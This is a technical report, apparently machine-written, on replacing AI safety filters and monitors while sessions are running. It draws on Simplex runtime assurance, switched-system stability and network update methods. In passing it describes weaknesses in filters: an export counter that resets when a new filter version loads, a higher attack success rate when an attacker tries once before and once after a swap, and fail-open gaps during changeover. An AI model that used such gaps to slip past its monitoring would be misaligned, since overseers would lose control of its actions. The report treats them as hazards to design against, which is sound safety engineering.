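# Replacing Safety Filters and Monitors While an AI System Is Running

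## What it means to replace a safety filter while the system is running

A safety filter is a component that can block, alter or reroute an input, an output or an action of an AI system before it takes effect. Operators often pair filters with monitors, which watch behaviour and raise an alarm, with or without the power to stop it. Both apply a policy, meaning the rules on what may pass and what should set off the alarm. (Control engineers also use "policy" for the rule by which a machine picks its own actions; the plainer word for that is controller.)

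Operators revise safety filters and monitors after release, sometimes while conversations and agent tasks are still running. A session is one continuous run of a conversation or an agent, together with its accumulated history. Researchers in reinforcement learning call it an episode. If an operator replaces a filter or monitor partway through a session, the old version governs the first part and the new version governs the rest. Engineers may have tested each version, or even proved it safe, but usually on sessions that the version handled from start to finish. A session that spans both versions can do something that neither was meant to allow.

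### What filters do, and why operators change them

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure OpenAI service runs every prompt and reply through classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. The main ones cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at four levels of severity. If a prompt exceeds the permitted level, the service returns an error message instead of an answer, and it stops a reply that exceeds the level while streaming to the user.

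Besides blocking a request, a classifier that detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware can trigger extra instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that steers the model, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The company also runs monitors over longer stretches of use. They summarize individual interactions and then examine each account's summaries together, because some misuse, such as an automated influence operation, may look like a violation only in aggregate.

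A safety filter for an agent has to check actions as well as text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places input filters where an agent takes in information, permission gates and sandboxes where it acts, and anomaly detectors after that. Claude Code, a coding agent, has a permission gate called auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, a second model reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests before they run. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Manual approval is the fallback here, meaning the safer or less capable component that takes over when a filter fires.

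Operators change filters because attackers or testers find weaknesses after deployment, because the filter blocks harmless work, or because the rules have changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for one such revision. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs and sent Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed. It was better overall, but it missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught.

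Some revisions take very little work. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) presents a filter that stops programmers from pasting passwords and confidential data into a coding agent. Its policy is a plain text file of 106 lines, and refining it from first draft to final version took about fifteen minutes. When a rule change is that quick, it can be tempting to push it to everyone at once.

### Four kinds of guarantee

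How much damage a replacement does depends on what the old and new versions guaranteed in the first place.

A per-decision guarantee covers each input or action separately. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a rule that denies any transfer above 10 credits. The filter can apply this rule using only the current request, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the session began. An operator can replace the filter between any two decisions, and every transfer will still have met the rule in force when it was checked.

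A whole-history guarantee covers everything that happens in a session, taken together. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which of these guarantees a monitor can enforce by watching a single run and stopping it. His example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs one variable to record whether it is in the state "no file read" or "file read". The variable starts at 0, which means "no file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read" and from then on stops any attempt to send.

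The guarantee depends on that variable being right. Load a fresh copy of the monitor after the program has read a file, and the variable stands at 0 again, so the next message goes out. Schneider's general result points the same way. Such a monitor can enforce only what he calls safety properties: if a run $\sigma$ falls outside the permitted set $\Gamma$, then some finite opening stretch of it is already beyond repair,

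$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\, \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma,$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps and $\tau$ is any continuation. The stretch runs from the first step of the session. A monitor that arrives at step 50 is judging a different sequence. Schneider also showed that monitors working in tandem enforce all of their policies at once, which might seem to settle the matter of replacement. It doesn't, because two monitors working one after the other are not in tandem, and neither of them watches the whole run.

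Recoverability is a guarantee about the present state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule, but no driver or computer can save it. What a filter has to protect is the recoverable set, the states from which a backup controller can still keep the system safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define it as

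$$\mathcal{R}^{\pi}(T;\mathcal{S}_0)=\{x_0\in\mathcal{C} : \varphi^{\pi}_t(x_0)\in\mathcal{C}\ \text{for all}\ t\in[0,T],\ \ \varphi^{\pi}_T(x_0)\in\mathcal{S}_0\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of states that break no rule, $\mathcal{S}_0$ is a smaller set in which the backup controller $\pi$ can keep the system indefinitely, and $\varphi^{\pi}_t(x_0)$ is the system's state after running that controller for time $t$ from $x_0$. In words, the backup must be able to bring the system into $\mathcal{S}_0$ within time $T$ without breaking a rule on the way.

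The set of recoverable states depends on the controller, which limits how well recoverability suits replacement partway through a run, even though its definition doesn't involve the past. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a wall and moving at 20 metres per second. A backup that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops it in 25 metres. A new version that brakes at 4, perhaps for passenger comfort, needs 50, so the car is recoverable under the old version but not under the new one. The guarantee therefore assumes that the state at takeover lies inside the new version's set. The takeover also takes time, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, includes enough lead time for sensing and switching delays among the conditions for a safe switch.

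*Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the idea to conversation, using an imagined dialogue in which a filter rewrites an AI's advice in advance to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The recoverable set of a conversation is far less clear than that of a car.

Statistical error rates are the guarantee that most classifiers come with, and the weakest of the four for any one session. Park and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 927 prompts. It stopped 355 of the 368 that it should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 17 of the 559 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 3.0% with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9% to 4.8%. These rates are averages over a set of prompts, and they hold in service only to the extent that the traffic resembles that set. Traffic in a session that another filter has already shaped for an hour may not resemble it. The rates also depend on the model. With the same policy file, Llama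 3.1 8B, a smaller general-purpose model, stopped only 64.1% of the prompts it should have stopped, and the false positive rate rose to 14.7%. A monitor that watches a single run also cannot enforce an average. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, lists "average execution time is three seconds" among the policies that a monitor cannot enforce.

An attacker who can try the same attack once before a filter is replaced and once after has a better chance of success than against either version alone, because the attack gets through if either version misses it. Apollo's results allow a rough estimate of this effect. Over all the attacks in that exercise, the miss rate fell from 12% with the old version to 7% with the new one. With a try at each version, the attacker would succeed with the 12% of attacks that the old version missed, plus the 2% of the other 88%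 that the new version missed, or close to 14% in all. The estimate combines figures from two test sets and assumes that a classifier returns the same verdict each time, so the exact number is unreliable.

### An export cap that resets

An invented example shows the trouble with whole-history guarantees. An agent answers questions from a customer database, and a filter caps exports at 100 records per session. The filter keeps a counter $c$, which starts at zero, and allows a request for $n$ records only if $c + n \le 100$.

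The agent has exported 90 records when the operator installs a new version of the filter with the same cap. The new version starts its counter at zero, as it would at the start of any session, so it allows another 100. The agent can therefore export up to 190 records in a session with a cap of 100. Each version enforced its cap on every request it handled, and an auditor who read either log alone would find nothing wrong. A second replacement could bring the total to 290, and $k$ replacements could bring it to $90 + 100k$.

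Ordinary testing would not catch this, because a test normally opens a new session. The rules "100 records per session" and "100 records since this version was loaded" differ only when the version loads after the session has started.

One remedy is to keep the counter outside the part that changes. In Peng and Wu's design, the policy is a short text that looks up how much a team has spent, and a separate trusted component maintains that count. An operator can rewrite the policy without touching the count. With this design, the new export filter would read 90 from the counter and allow 10 more. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) also keeps policy and session state outside the agents it governs. In 30 tests of rules changed after deployment, 27 passed and three failed because of borderline cases in matching actions to rules. The new rules had reached the point of enforcement in all 30 tests.

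A shared counter can still let a team exceed its limit if two checks overlap. Peng and Wu describe a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to transfer 1. Both checks read 9, both transfers go ahead, and the team has spent 11. The same could happen if an old and a new filter run side by side for a few seconds during a changeover.

Keeping a count of past exports does not help if the session has already exceeded the new limit. If the new cap is 50 records and the session has exported 90, it is in breach before the new version makes any decisions. The new version can refuse all further exports, but somebody has to decide whether the new rule was meant to cover the whole session or only what comes after the replacement.

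### The choices at the moment of change

The operator has five basic options for a session in progress, and can combine some of them.

Pinning keeps the session on the version it started with. The old guarantee still holds in full, but any known weakness stays open until the session ends. Claude Code used to handle auto mode this way. When an administrator turned it off, a session already running in that mode kept it until the session ended.

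Switching immediately closes the weakness but loses whatever the old version had recorded, which is how the 190 records get out. Claude Code now takes a running session out of auto mode as soon as the administrator's setting reaches it. A switch can also happen while a decision is being made. If a user changes modes while the classifier is still checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have required one. It then asks the user or, in the mode that never asks, denies the action.

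A third option is to wait for quiescence, a moment when the part to be replaced is idle and no unfinished work depends on it. This avoids half-made decisions, but in a busy session such a moment may not come for a long time, and the old version keeps making decisions until then. Waiting alone also doesn't preserve the counter, so an idle filter whose counter is at 90 still loses that value when it is replaced.

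State transfer passes the old version's counters, flags and memory to the new version. Someone must write and test the translation between the two, and sometimes no translation is possible. For example, if the old filter counted rows and the new one counts distinct customers, a count of 90 rows could mean 90 customers or three.

The operator can also end the session and let the user open another. Each version of the filter then runs from the beginning of a session, but the user loses the context built up so far, and an agent may leave a job half done, with only some of the files changed.

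### When the filter itself breaks

Replacing a filter can leave a gap after the old one stops and before the new one starts working. During the gap, the system either lets everything through (fails open) or blocks everything (fails closed), depending on how its designers set it to behave when a filter breaks.

Both fail-open and fail-closed designs are in use. Microsoft's content filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the response includes an error note that the developer can look for. PolicyGuard fails closed on any error, including a wait of more than ten seconds. Park and colleagues explain that a leaked secret cannot be taken back, while a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer. Claude Code also denies an action when the classifier returns no verdict.

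Failing closed can be dangerous because some systems cannot safely stop everything. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions when its gate breaks but still allows a short list of pre-authorised emergency actions, such as stopping motion, releasing a dangerous force or calling for human help.

Some guarantees depend on the system's whole history, such as a limit on the total number of records released. Failing open, which means letting outputs through while no filter is running, undermines these guarantees even after the gap ends. Records released during the gap are never counted, so the new filter starts with a count that is too low, even if the state transfer is faultless.

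## Replacing a controller while the plant runs: the Simplex architecture

Long before AI operators, factory engineers had to choose between stopping a system and changing it while it ran. Stopping a production line is expensive, and a bad software change can stop it anyway. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had raised a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The improvement needed only simple edits to the control logic, but the technician who wrote the programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had taken the whole process down, so the line manager refused to adopt it. In another example, connecting one new machine to the rest of a factory cost several times as much as the machine itself.

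Running spare copies of the software doesn't help much with upgrades. Plants that need high reliability often run the same program on several computers and act on the majority's output, and Sha and colleagues point out a paradox in upgrading such a system. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the plant acts on the faulty output.

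Simplex, an architecture developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, lets controllers that behave differently replace each other, as long as each meets the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues call this analytic redundancy. One of their examples is the oxygen mask on an airliner, which can replace the pressurised air system in keeping passengers alive. *Dependable system upgrade* (1998) uses the same idea to upgrade real-time control software without a shutdown.

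The system replaces a controller in four stages. It starts the new controller alongside the old one. It then feeds the new controller live sensor data and any state the old one has to pass on, and monitors the output without using it. It waits for that output to settle, because a controller that starts without state information can jolt the plant (the machine or process being controlled). Finally, it turns the old controller's output off and the new one's on. If several controllers have to change together, the system waits for all the new ones to settle, switches to them at the same moment, and goes back to the old ones if any switch fails.

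In an early demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps moving its base. Members of the audience could rewrite the control software as it ran and insert any bug they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but could not degrade it. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the method to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard step in making semiconductors in which an electrically excited gas lays a thin film on a wafer. An interruption partway through could ruin the wafer, so the process is a fair test of changing software during a run.

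### How Simplex keeps the plant safe

Splitting the control system into an advanced controller, a backup controller and a decision module protects the pendulum from the audience's bugs. A trial period alone could not have done this, because a bug may stay hidden until after the switch to the new controller.

The advanced controller does the plant's normal work. It may be complicated, experimental or learned from data. The backup is simple enough for engineers to prove safe, though it usually performs worse. The decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and hands control to the backup if the command would take the plant to a state the backup could not recover it from. The decision module and the backup together make up a safety filter. The names of the two controllers vary; Lui Sha's 2001 article on the design calls them the high-performance and high-assurance subsystems.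 *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) takes Sha's article as its starting point.

The decision module needs a description of the recoverable set that it can check many times a second. For a linear system, engineers often use an ellipsoid. Suppose that the plant's state $x$ changes according to $\dot{x} = Ax$ while the backup is in control, with $x = 0$ as the point of rest. Engineers look for a function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ that is positive everywhere except at rest and always falls as the plant moves. Such a function, called a Lyapunov function, behaves like the energy of a system with friction. To find one, they choose a positive definite matrix $Q$ and solve

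$$A^\top P + PA = -Q, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \dot{V}(x) = -x^\top Q x < 0 .$$

Because $V$ can only fall, a plant that is inside the ellipsoid

$$\mathcal{E} = \{x : x^\top P x \le c\}$$

stays inside it for as long as the backup runs. Engineers then make $c$ as large as they can without letting the ellipsoid cross a safety limit. For a limit of the form $a^\top x \le 1$, the largest value is $c = 1/(a^\top P^{-1} a)$.

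For example, suppose a cart runs on a track that ends 1 metre either side of its centre. The cart has position $p$ and velocity $v$, and the backup applies an acceleration of $-p - v$. With $Q$ as the identity matrix, the equation gives $V = 1.5p^2 + pv + v^2$, and the largest ellipse that fits on the track has $c = 1.25$. At the centre, the cart may move at up to 1.12 metres per second. It may move outward at up to 0.72 metres per second when it is 50 centimetres from the centre, and at only about 0.04 when it is 90 centimetres away.

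The ellipse is conservative. It excludes a cart 90 centimetres out and moving outward at 0.1 metres per second, although this backup would stop the cart within a centimetre. The backup therefore takes over more often than it needs to, which reduces performance but does not endanger the cart.

At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the proposed command would put the plant in. If that state is inside the ellipsoid, the module lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) derives this sort of switching logic from the plant's possible trajectories. The logic chooses a controller again in every sampling period.

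The safety proof is a short induction. The plant starts inside the ellipsoid. If the decision module passes a command, the plant is still inside at the next step. If the module rejects the command, the backup runs and keeps the plant inside. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace it at any step, even with a worse one. The check uses only the plant's present state, so the replacement cannot lose a counter or flag that the check needs. Simplex belongs to a family of methods called runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general advantage of these methods, which is that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller.

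That controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system detected the coming crash without having to determine why the pilot had stopped flying, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

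Engineers can replace the controller freely only if they also protect the filter from it. A faulty controller could bypass the filter by sending commands straight to a valve, or stop the filter from running by using up the processor's time. In the 1995 design, the advanced controller connects to the rest of the system only through the unit that contains the backup, and engineers can give that unit priority on the processor.

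### Replacing the backup

The proof does depend on the backup, because the recoverable set changes with it, as in the earlier case of the car with gentler brakes. To stop from speed $v$ while braking at a rate $a$, a car needs a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second with a wall 30 metres ahead. The current filter assumes that the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second squared, so the car can stop in 25 metres. An engineer then loads a stricter filter that assumes only 5, perhaps to allow for wet roads. Under that assumption the car needs 40 metres to stop, which puts it outside the new recoverable set. At 30 metres from the wall, the new set includes speeds only up to $\sqrt{2 \cdot 5 \cdot 30} \approx 17.3$ metres per second. The new filter's proof assumes that the car starts inside this set, so it doesn't cover a car going faster than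 that.

The outcome depends on how much braking the road allows. If the brakes can deliver 8 metres per second squared, a full emergency stop still leaves the car 5 metres short of the wall, but there is no proof that it will. If they can deliver only 5, the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second, and the old filter's guarantee was already false before anyone replaced it.

A car braking towards a fixed wall also gets closer to the wall as it brakes, so its speed has to fall well below 17.3 metres per second. If the old backup brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car enters the new recoverable set after just over a second. By then it has travelled 16.7 metres, slowed to about 11.5 metres per second and has 13.3 metres left.

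The condition for a safe handover at time $t_s$ is therefore

$$x(t_s) \in \mathcal{R}_{\text{new}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{new}}$ is the new backup's recoverable set. If the takeover itself takes time, every state that the plant could reach in the meantime has to be in the set as well. Until the condition holds, the old filter must stay in charge.

The operator may have to wait a long time for the plant to enter the new recoverable set. If the old backup always brings the plant to a state inside that set, the operator can run it to make the handover possible within a known time. This works for the car because a stationary car is recoverable with almost any brakes. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple resting state, so its engineers would need to find a manoeuvre that both backups can continue safely.

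If the decision module and the backup are separate pieces of software, the order of replacement matters too. Suppose the new backup brakes at only 5 metres per second squared and an engineer installs it before updating the module. The old module will let the car come within 25 metres of the wall at 20 metres per second, but the new backup needs 40 metres to stop. If the engineer updates the module first, it switches to the old backup at 40 metres, and the car stops in 25. This order also works if the car is already 30 metres from the wall when the module is updated. The car is then outside the new recoverable set, so the new module switches to the old backup, which can still stop it. When the new recoverable set is larger than the old one, the safe order is to replace the backup first.

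No backup controller can keep the plant safe starting from every state. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest set of states that any permissible controller could keep safe. A particular backup usually covers only part of this set, and the handover is easier to arrange if that part is large. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) therefore aim for a large safe region when designing the backup, and add a deadline by which it must have corrected the plant's course. Engineers can also learn the boundary of a safe region from data, but they then need a statistical monitor to warn them when the learned boundary stops fitting the plant.

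### Stable controllers that are unstable in alternation

Repeated replacement brings a further problem. Two controllers can each bring a plant to rest and yet drive it away from rest when they take turns. The control theorist Michael Branicky gave what has become the standard example, with the matrices

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -100 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

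Both have eigenvalues of about $-1 \pm 31.6i$, so under either one alone the state spirals in towards zero. The spiral is tall and narrow under $A_1$ and short and wide under $A_2$. If the state starts at $(1, 0)$ under $A_1$, a quarter turn takes about 0.05 seconds and brings it to $(0, -3.0)$. If the system then switches to $A_2$, the next quarter turn takes the state to $(-9.1, 0)$. Two more switches, each followed by a quarter turn, complete the circle and leave the state 82 times as far from zero as it was 0.2 seconds earlier. Without switching, a full turn under either controller would have shrunk the distance by 18%.

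Limiting how often the controllers change prevents this. Give each controller $i$ its own Lyapunov function $V_i$. Suppose that $V_i$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\lambda$ while controller $i$ is running, and that at any given state no controller's function is more than $\mu$ times another's:

$$\dot{V}_i \le -\lambda V_i, \qquad V_j(x) \le \mu V_i(x).$$

Running a controller for time $t$ multiplies the current function by at most $e^{-\lambda t}$. A switch changes which function applies, and can multiply the value by at most $\mu$. After a total time $T$ with $N$ switches,

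$$V(T) \le \mu^{N} e^{-\lambda T}\, V(0).$$

Now let the switches come on average at least $\tau$ seconds apart, with an allowance of $N_0$ extra switches for occasional bursts, so that $N \le N_0 + T/\tau$. Substituting gives

$$V(T) \le \mu^{N_0}\, e^{\left(\frac{\ln \mu}{\tau} - \lambda\right) T}\, V(0),$$

which shrinks to zero if

$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}.$$

The quantity $\tau$ is the average dwell time. For $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, the bound is $1.386/0.5$, or about 2.8 seconds, so an operator could replace the controller every three seconds indefinitely and the plant would still settle. A burst of quick changes is also acceptable if a long enough pause follows. If all the controllers share one Lyapunov function, then $\mu = 1$, the bound is zero, and the operator can switch between them at any rate.

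For Branicky's matrices, the functions $V_1 = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $V_2 = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$ give $\mu = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, so the bound is 1.15 seconds. The bound is nearly tight here, since badly timed switches 1.14 seconds apart would still make the state grow slowly.

Checking the handover condition at every switch would keep a plant safe even if the controllers alternated quickly, because the plant would always be inside the recoverable set of whichever backup was running. In Branicky's example, the state would grow only until the condition blocked the next switch. But the plant might never come to rest. A backup that needs three seconds to recover the plant may never finish if somebody replaces it every second, even if each replacement is safe. Engineers can work out $\mu$ and $\lambda$ for a machine they have modelled, but it is hard to say what the corresponding quantities would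 be for a conversation.

### Handing control back

In the early Simplex designs, an advanced controller that had proposed an unrecoverable command stayed off until a person re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network as the advanced controller, retrains it while it is off, and re-enables it automatically.

While the backup runs the plant, the network keeps generating commands, but these have no effect. A simulation computes what each command would have done, and training penalises those that would have taken the plant outside the recoverable set. By the time the network regains control, it has changed and nobody has verified the new version. The safety proof still holds because it never relied on the network.

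The rule for returning control has to be stricter than the rule for taking it away, or control would keep switching between the two controllers. One test system was a simulated rover that moves at up to 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it can always stop within 0.2 metres. It has to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the filter adds a centimetre for gaps between the sensors' lines of sight. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

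Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The backup intervened in 456 of the runs, and these interventions produced about 71,000 retraining updates for the network. They then tested the network without the filter on 1,000 random starts. After retraining, the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller if the obstacles were elsewhere.

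The team also simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup can only switch the pump off, because no controller can remove insulin already in the body. A deliberately under-trained network triggered the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

Another experiment by Phan and colleagues suggests what could happen if an operator removes or loosens the filter around a controller. They trained controllers for an inverted pendulum in two ways. In one, the filter replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command, and the controller learned only from the replacement. In the other, the controller's own unrecoverable command stayed in the training data with a penalty. When tested without correction, the controllers trained on corrected commands proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs,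 while those trained with penalties never did. A controller whose mistakes have always been corrected may not have learned to avoid them, and an engineer may discover this only after loosening its filter.

### Doing without a proven backup

All these designs need a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement, so engineers can replace the backup as easily as the advanced controller.

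In one version of Simplex, the decision module always stores a plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked and that will keep the system safe forever. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with that command, and the decision module checks the plan by simulation. If the plan is safe, the module stores it in place of the old one and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command in the stored plan.

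The proof is again by induction. If the stored plan is safe at the start, and only a safe plan can replace it, then the stored plan is safe at every step, whatever either controller proposes and whenever an engineer replaces one.

Mehmood and colleagues tried this with simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The advanced controller steered each aircraft straight for the far side. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that had mostly been analysed with two aircraft at a time. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot limit for a near miss. With the decision module enforcing a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. In a test with fifteen aircraft, the networks alone were again unsafe, but the decision module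 kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The decision module is still a trusted part, and replacing it raises the handover problem again, because a new module needs a safe plan before it makes its first decision. In the F-16 tests, the initial plan was for every aircraft to circle clockwise. This avoids collisions when the aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle, but it might cause one if they are in the middle of a crossing. The new module therefore has to take over the old module's current plan and check it against its own rules.

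Even after a perfect transfer, the state a new module inherits may already break its rules. If the module requires 2,000 feet of separation and two aircraft are 1,602 feet apart when it takes over, no plan can pass the check. An export filter has the same problem if it inherits a count of 90 records under a new cap of 50. The engineers have to decide in advance what the module should do in such a case, for example by setting a temporary rule that the distance must not shrink any further.

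The plans are also reliable only if the simulation that checks them is accurate. Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model of the system, and note that proving a backup safe in advance also requires one. For seven simulated robots, the check took about 2 milliseconds even when it allowed for random disturbances to their motion.

### Changing backups during a recovery

In a more recent design, the decision module checks the handover condition as part of its normal operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot with several backup controllers, each with its own certified recoverable set. The decision module can switch between them during a recovery. The robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path. A slow backup, which drives at 1 metre per second, can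 recover it from a wider range of positions than a fast one, which drives at 1.5 metres per second and generally finishes sooner. The module can start a recovery with the slow backup and switch to the fast one when the predicted next state is inside the fast one's recoverable set.

Jäger and colleagues use no fixed dwell time. The module may change only to a backup with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so with a finite list of backups the changes must eventually stop. The robot's main controller regains control once the state is inside the current backup's ellipsoid. They argue that a common Lyapunov function makes any pattern of switching stable there. That argument is less convincing if the main controller is an uncertified neural network, because the network is not guaranteed to reduce the function's value. The robot's safety then depends on the module's check of each command.

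The team first tested the design in a simulation that used the same equations as the proofs. In each run, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path in all 4,000 runs. With both backups available, the main controller could stray 0.44 metres on average before the module intervened, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slow backup and 0.39 metres with only the fast one.

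One step was not enough in a more realistic simulation with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, where the robot strayed up to 3.3 metres. The researchers then drove a real robot around circular paths, again with injected faults. The table gives the real robot's largest distance from the path at each look-ahead time.

| Look-ahead | Fast backup only | Slow backup only | Both, with changes between them |
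|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 9.46 m | 11.44 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 1.69 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0.57 m | 0.58 m |

With a half-second look-ahead, each backup kept the robot within its limit when used alone, with no violations in a combined 86 interventions. When the module could switch between the two backups, there were three violations in 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues trace these to the module switching directly to the fast backup during a recovery. Three is a small number, but such failures are to be expected if the handover condition holds in the model while the real robot's state is slightly different. A longer look-ahead adds a margin for that difference, and at 0.75 seconds the violations stopped.

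In a final test on an urban track, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human operator. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in all three runs, and the network needed about one brief intervention per run.

The module's check takes 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle. Certifying a backup takes much longer. Verifying a single configuration took about 100 minutes on a laptop, so the module can choose only among backups that engineers have already certified. If those backups all share a flaw, engineers will need well over an hour to certify a replacement, and the robot has to be somewhere safe in the meantime.

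## Changing network rules while packets are in flight

Every command in a Simplex system passes through one decision module, but a computer network often has no such single point. Its safety filter may be a set of rules spread over dozens of switches, the machines that pass packets of data from link to link, and an operator can't change them all at the same instant. Packets take time to cross the network, so one switch can apply the old rules to a packet and the next switch can apply the new ones.

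*Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) shows how to prevent this in software-defined networks, where one central program installs the rules on every switch. (Network engineers call that program the controller, but the word has had a different meaning so far in this report.) Even in these networks, the switches change rules at different times, because the program's commands reach them after different delays.

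### A packet that escapes inspection

One example is a network with four groups of users: unknown hosts, guests, students and faculty. Its policy is to block SSH, a remote login protocol, from unknown hosts and guests, and to allow all other traffic. An entry switch sends each group's traffic to one of three filtering switches, F1, F2 and F3, which sit between it and the internet. At first, F1 inspects all traffic from unknown hosts and guests. When that traffic grows, the operator wants F2 to inspect some of it.

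| Switch | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Unknown and guests to F1, students to F2, faculty to F3 | Unknown to F1, guests to F2, students and faculty to F3 |
| F1 | Block SSH | Block SSH |
| F2 | Allow everything | Block SSH |
| F3 | Allow everything | Allow everything |

The old and new rules each enforce the policy. But suppose the operator updates the entry switch first. A guest's SSH packet now goes to F2, which still has its old rules and allows everything, so the packet reaches the internet uninspected. The old rules would have sent it to F1, and the new rules would have stopped it at F2. If the operator updates F2 first, F2 blocks SSH from students, whose traffic still goes there.

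One safe order is to move the students' traffic to F3, wait for packets already on their way to F2 to get through, tell F2 to block SSH, and only then send F2 the guests' traffic. Finding such an order takes careful reasoning even in a network this small, and sometimes there isn't one. *Consistent Updates for Software-Defined Networks* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with two filters, one inspecting untrusted traffic and the other letting trusted traffic through, whose roles the operator wants to swap. Neither filter can change its rules until its current traffic has moved to the other, but that traffic can't move until the other filter's rules have changed. The swap is impossible unless the entry switch can inspect traffic in the meantime.

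Changing every switch at the same instant would not help either. An untrusted packet could leave the entry switch for the inspecting filter just before the change. By the time it arrived, that filter would have stopped inspecting, and the packet would go through unchecked.

### Stamping each packet with a version

The remedy is to give every packet a version number as it enters the network and have every switch apply the rules with that number. Each packet then follows either the old rules or the new rules throughout, a property Reitblatt and colleagues call per-packet consistency. The update has four steps.

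1. The central program installs the new rules on the internal switches and leaves the old ones in place. Each new rule applies only to packets stamped with a 2. All packets still carry a 1, so the new rules have no effect yet.
2. The program updates the switches at the edge of the network, one by one, so that they stamp incoming packets with a 2 and forward them by the new rules.
3. It waits for the packets stamped 1 to leave the network, which engineers call draining.
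4. It deletes the old rules.

In the firewall example, a guest's SSH packet goes to F1 if it is stamped 1 and to F2 if it is stamped 2, and both filters block it. A student's SSH packet that was already on its way to F2 is stamped 1, so F2 applies its old rule and lets the packet through. The edge switches stamp every incoming packet, so a sender cannot choose the more permissive version.

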